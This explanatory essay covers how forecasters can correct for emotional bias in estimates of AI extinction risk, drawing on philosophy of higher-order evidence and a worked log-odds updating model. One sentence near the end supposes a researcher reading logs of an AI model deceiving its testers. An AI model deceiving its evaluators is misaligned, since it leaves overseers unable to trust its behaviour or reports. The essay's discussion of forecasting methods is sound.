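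The two sides started from different assumptions, and a person can hold either set in any mood. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so a claim that something will kill everyone within decades needs very strong evidence. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which sceptics distrusted as a way to forecast.

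The institute doesn't rule out "non-epistemic factors", meaning influences other than evidence and argument, and cites research on motivated thinking, but it didn't test for them. For both groups, learning that their peers had changed their minds by 2030 would have been among the best reasons to change their own. This could reflect conformity, a non-epistemic factor, but the institute thinks participants were more likely to treat such a shift as a sign that important new information had appeared.

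The sceptics were not especially cheerful about AI. Some considered even a 1% risk of catastrophe much too high. The institute also asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause one of them, and the sceptics gave 30%. If an optimistic temperament had kept the sceptics' estimate for 2100 at 0.12%, it should have lowered their thousand-year estimate too.

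## How to adjust someone else's estimate for emotional bias

In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptics could have attributed the concerned group's estimates to fear, and the concerned group could have attributed the sceptics' estimates to denial. Neither explanation would have shown that an estimate was wrong. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from.

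In an essay from the 1940s, the writer C. S. Lewis used the name Bulverism for dismissing a claim by explaining why someone makes it. He named it after an invented boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man. Lewis also imagined a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. Someone who wants to know whether this is wishful thinking has to work through the sum, because studying the man's psychology won't help.

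A LessWrong commenter raised the same objection to Valentine's theory that childhood trauma drives fear of AI, finding it too much like Bulverism. Valentine replied that he didn't mean that people who disagreed with him were automatically wrong. Another commenter thought his post went further than ordinary Bulverism, because it implied that the community's members were also in no state to check their own arguments. They added that people outside LessWrong predict catastrophe too, and asked how their argument could become wrong because LessWrong had adopted it.

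The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who thinks Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. Likewise, if a researcher "only says 40% because she saw the test results", that could be a reason to trust her estimate.

### Relying on a number without its argument

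Lewis's advice suits a reader who can check the reasoning behind an estimate. If a colleague explains each step in her estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and he can check them all, her mood makes no difference. But if he has only her number, and raises his own estimate because she said 40%, he is relying on her judgment, and it is sensible to ask whether her mood has biased it.

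A colleague's emotional state can matter to one person and not to another. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) imagines solving a logic puzzle and then learning that his coffee contained a drug that ruins such reasoning in 80% of people but leaves them feeling normal. He should become much less sure of his answer, but a friend who knows about the coffee and has solved the same puzzle without the drug has no reason to change hers. The drug would matter to her only if she planned to copy his answer, which is roughly what a reader does with a colleague's 40% estimate.

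He still needs evidence that her mood has probably affected the number. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. The experimenters then reveal that hidden cues in a video primed half of the participants towards a particular reading of the data. A participant who found the data convincing now has a serious reason to doubt her conclusion. She can't argue that she wasn't misled because pet therapy works, since that assumes the belief in question. The experimenter could also be under some hidden influence, but she needn't worry about it without a particular reason to think so.

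Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. By this standard, a reader can't argue that only fear could have produced a colleague's estimate of 40% because the risk of extinction is obviously tiny. The possibility that the colleague is in a bad mood isn't enough either, since anyone might be.

*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) sets out what a reader needs before discounting someone's judgment as biased. If the suspected source of bias is distress, the reader must have reason to think that distress biases this kind of judgment and that it affected this particular one. The reader must also have searched properly for anything that offsets the bias and found nothing. Ballantyne's example, borrowed from Christensen, is a father who prefers his own son's performance at a school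 music contest. Most people would discount the father's opinion, but they should hesitate if he judges such contests for a living and has trained himself not to favour his own students.

The argument for discounting a distressed AI researcher's estimate usually has gaps. Sadness and fear raised estimates in several experiments, but anger sometimes lowered them and dread sometimes led to wishful thinking. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, she may have settled on that number before her distress began. She may also have offset any bias by spending months on the forecast and showing drafts to calmer colleagues, which a critic can easily forget to check.

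People are also unreliable judges of who is biased. Ballantyne cites research showing that they see more bias in others than in themselves, and are especially quick to see it in people who disagree with them. In one study, students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more biased by self-interest than students who supported it did. A reader who considers extinction unlikely will probably notice fear behind a 40% estimate sooner than denial behind a 1% estimate. He could decide how much to correct for a colleague's mood before he learns her estimate, although none of these studies tested that precaution.

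### A model of the adjustment

A simple model shows how much a colleague's mood should matter. All its quantities are in log-odds:

report = truth + ordinary error + emotional shift

"Truth" here means the estimate that the best available evidence would support. The reader has an estimate of his own, and moves part of the way towards the report after subtracting the shift he expects:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (report − expected shift − old estimate)

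w = V(old) / [V(old) + V(error) + V(shift)]

V stands for variance, a measure of uncertainty, so w is larger when the reader is unsure of his own view and smaller when he thinks the report is unreliable.

Suppose the reader gives a 10% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and his colleague says 40%. In log-odds, these are −2.20 and −0.41, a gap of 1.79. If his estimate and her ordinary error each have a variance of 1, and her mood has no effect, w is one half, so he moves halfway, to −1.30, or about 21%. These variances and the emotional shifts below are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI forecasters.

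Now suppose he learns that she is in an emotional state but doesn't know which way it shifts her estimate. He might assume a shift of about 0.5 that is equally likely to be up or down, which has an average of zero and a variance of 0.25. This reduces w from 0.50 to 0.44, and his final estimate is about 20%. If he instead has good reason to expect an average upward shift of 0.5, with the same variance, his final estimate is about 16%.

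| What the reader assumes about her mood | New estimate if she says 40% | New estimate if she says 2% |
|---|---|---|
| It has no effect | 21% | 4.5% |
| It shifts her estimate by about 0.5, direction unknown | 20% | 5% |
| It raises her estimate by 0.5 on average | 16% | 4% |
| It lowers her estimate by 0.5 on average | 24% | 6% |

Learning only that she is emotional changes his answer by about a point, because a shift of unknown direction only adds noise. Learning the direction changes it by about another four points. Vavova reaches the same conclusion without a model, saying that people can't, in general, correct for an influence without knowing how it has influenced them. Her priming experiment also fits the model. If priming shifts people up by 1 and affects half of them, the average shift is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, so a reader who hears 40% from a participant should end at about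 16%.

The last column shows the test applied to a cheerful colleague who says 2%. If the reader has reason to think that hope or denial has lowered her estimate by 0.5 in log-odds, he should end at about 6% instead of 4.5%. That change is small in percentage points, but in log-odds it is about as large as the change from 21% to 16%. A reader who lowers frightened people's estimates and leaves calm people's unchanged will end up too low, unless he has evidence that calm people's feelings don't affect their estimates. One reason to doubt that is that Garrett's relaxed participants gave more weight to good news than to bad.

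In every row, the reader ends up between his own estimate and hers. To ignore her 40%, he would have to believe that her mood had raised it by the whole gap of 1.79, more than five times the effect of the sad newspaper story in Johnson and Tversky's experiments. One of Valentine's critics on LessWrong similarly argued that strong arguments for catastrophe are still some evidence unless the psychological effects are overwhelming. The critic cited an open letter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, as proof that the arguments persuade experts as well as amateurs.

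The other person's mood matters less to a reader who already has a firm view. If the variance of his own estimate is 0.25 instead of 1, her estimate of 40% raises his from 10% to about 14% when he ignores her mood, and to about 12% when he assumes the upward shift of 0.5.

The model also requires his estimate and hers to rest on separate evidence. If both come from the same essays, he is double counting, and should move less whatever her mood. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) develops a more general model for several experts and handles this overlap by giving everyone a common starting estimate based on their shared background information. A reader with private knowledge then enters his own estimate as if he were one more expert.

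### High estimates without any gloom

A reader can also mistake ordinary error for emotional bias. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) propose that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors, which alone can produce systematic biases.

Suppose a researcher estimates how often a certain safeguard fails from the cases she remembers. The true rate is 2%, but she misclassifies 5% of cases at random, counting some failures as successes and some successes as failures. Because there are far more successes to misclassify, she will count about 6.8% of the cases as failures. This raises her estimate by about 1.3 in log-odds, even if her mood has no effect on it.

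Slips of this kind push estimates towards 50%. If her estimates of rare good events are also too high, that is a sign of either such slips or a habit of avoiding small numbers.

### When averaging removes mood

The effects of mood may cancel out when a reader averages many people's estimates. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) divides forecasters' errors into bias and noise and suggests removing the bias before combining the forecasts. The order matters because averaging reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share.

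Using the example's invented variances, suppose each of N colleagues makes an ordinary error with a variance of 1, independent of the others, and mood adds a variance of 0.25. If their moods are independent, the variance of the average error is (1 + 0.25)/N. If they all share one mood, it is 1/N + 0.25, which stays above 0.25 however large N is. The table gives the typical error of the average as a standard deviation in log-odds.

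| Number of colleagues | Independent moods | One shared mood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

The average estimate of five colleagues with independent moods is slightly more precise than that of a hundred who share a mood. A large survey will therefore mostly average out the effects of bad sleep and sick children, but not the effect of years of dread in a close community.

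Moods can also bias estimates in the same direction even when they have separate causes. If a hundred researchers each fear AI for a different reason, and fear usually raises estimates, their average will be too high.

The method of averaging also matters. Suppose two people would both say 10% on a neutral day, but mood shifts one up and the other down by 0.5 in log-odds. They now say about 15.5% and 6.3%, which have a mean of 10.9%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 10%. The difference is small here, but it grows with the size of the shifts. In a large group, taking the median also avoids most of the problem.

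Agreement within a group is little reason to trust its estimate if the whole group shares a mood. White thinks that learning about irrelevant influences on a belief is troubling only because it points to disagreement, as when a philosopher realises that he would have held the opposite view if he had studied elsewhere. Vavova replies that a dictator could brainwash an entire population, and that the absence of dissent would not make its beliefs reliable. If she is right, agreement within a laboratory where everyone is frightened, or where everyone is excited, doesn't show that the laboratory's average estimate is reliable.

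Some surveys let experts compare their reasons before they answer again. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave ratings and reasons over three anonymous rounds, saw other people's, and could then change their answers. Anonymity should reduce deference to famous colleagues. Exchanging reasons can clear up misunderstandings about definitions, but could equally spread alarm from one expert to another. The researchers concede that some biases may have inflated the results, but note that the results were broadly within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms. That is a loose test, because 1% and 10% are an order of magnitude apart, a gap of about 2.4 in log-odds, which is nearly five times the emotional shift in the example.

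### Checks a reader can make

The most useful thing to ask for is the colleague's argument. Suppose her 40% comes from multiplying five steps that she puts at about 83% each. If the reader knows of a safeguard she has overlooked and thinks one step deserves 50%, that change lowers her estimate to 24%. He can make this correction without any theory about her feelings. Asking for steps won't necessarily make her own answer less emotional, since the same mood can affect all five. The studies described here did not test whether breaking down an AI catastrophe estimate reduces the effect of mood. Giving her more time may help, since Finucane's hurried participants seemed to rely more on feeling.

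He can also ask her again on other days. If her moods on four days are unrelated, averaging her answers cuts the variance from passing moods to a quarter. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a mood that lasts all year. She may also repeat her first answer from memory. The Barcelona text-message study found that risk ratings vary with passing moods, but did not test whether an average over several days is more accurate.

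Questions about unrelated risks could show whether an expert tends to overestimate or underestimate risks in general. Risks with known frequencies are better for this than asteroids alone, because an expert who gives a high figure for asteroids may have a considered view of how fragile civilisation is. If her estimates for ten common causes of death are too high by 0.3 in log-odds on average, the reader has a rough idea of how much to subtract from the log-odds of her AI estimate, provided she doesn't overestimate the frequency of pleasant events by as much. But this check can miss a fear of AI itself. And although pessimism about different risks was correlated in the existential-risk tournament, that doesn't show that subtracting the shared part makes anyone more accurate.

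The reader can also ask the forecaster what caused her feeling. If she says her landlord is evicting her, he has reason to suspect that her mood has affected the number, and reason not to treat her alarm as a sign of danger. If she says she has just read the logs of a model deceiving its testers, he should ask to see the logs. The question might also help her discount the feeling herself, though experiments on that effect have had mixed results.

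Worry and probability are also worth asking about separately. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 risks when experts named those that most concerned them, but twentieth when specialists rated severity. The researchers suggest that risks outside people's own expertise may have seemed more salient, or that the severity scale missed something people cared about.

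Scored forecasts are the only check that compares her judgments with what happened. With enough of them, statisticians can separate consistent bias from random noise and from a lack of information. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies this method to language models trained to forecast under different scoring rules. Using more relevant information was the largest source of improvement for a model trained on the Brier score, while reduced noise accounted for a comparatively large part of the improvement for one trained on a logarithmic score. Two human forecasters with equal scores could differ in the same way. The reader can subtract bias and average out noise, but can't supply information the forecaster didn't have.

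The model for several experts defines a forecaster's bias using the point halfway between her average report for events that happened and her average report for events that didn't. Suppose the events happen half the time, so the shared starting point is 0 in log-odds. If she averages 1.5 for those that happened and −0.5 for those that didn't, the halfway point is 0.5, so her bias is 0.5.

A reader needs a long record to detect a lean of that size. If a forecaster's estimates are usually near 50%, about 100 resolved questions are enough to clearly distinguish a lean of 0.5 from chance. If they are usually near 10%, the reader needs about 400, because so few of the events happen. Few AI researchers have a public record that long. The record would also cover short-range questions, so a lean that appears only when the forecaster thinks about extinction would not show up in it.

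### Adjusting one's own estimate

A researcher who suspects that her mood has biased her estimate can't check by rereading her arguments, because the same mood may affect the second reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates the problem with Aisha, a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to be short of oxygen, which impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

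Many philosophers think she should lose confidence in her answer. Others object that her oxygen supply has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank. If her calculation was correct, the instrument readings still support it, and doubting herself takes her further from the truth. Some of these philosophers say she should believe she has enough fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Oddly, if she kept her confidence this way on every such flight, she could count each answer as a success and conclude that thin air never affects her.

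A forecaster who wants to be accurate on average does better to lose some confidence, but she has to know where to move her estimate. If a researcher puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 30%, and has good evidence that sadness raised her answer by 0.34 in log-odds, she should subtract the full 0.34, which lowers her estimate to about 23%. A reader who used her estimate in forming his own would subtract only part of the 0.34, because he gave her report only part of the weight. If she doesn't know whether her mood raised or lowered her answer, she can move it part of the way towards a number that her mood didn't influence, such as the median from a survey taken in a quieter month.

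Psychologists often recommend arguing against one's first answer. Ballantyne warns that people who try hard to do this often end up more convinced that they were right. The difficulty of finding good objections may reassure them, much as difficulty seemed to sway participants in the tsunami study. If so, a researcher may do better to look for two or three objections than for ten.

Ballantyne is pessimistic about people's ability to detect their own biases, which introspection mostly fails to reveal. He points to deans and journal editors, who step aside from decisions in which they have a personal interest. A researcher who is going through a personal crisis when she has to give a government a probability of extinction could do the same and let a colleague who isn't in crisis set the final figure.
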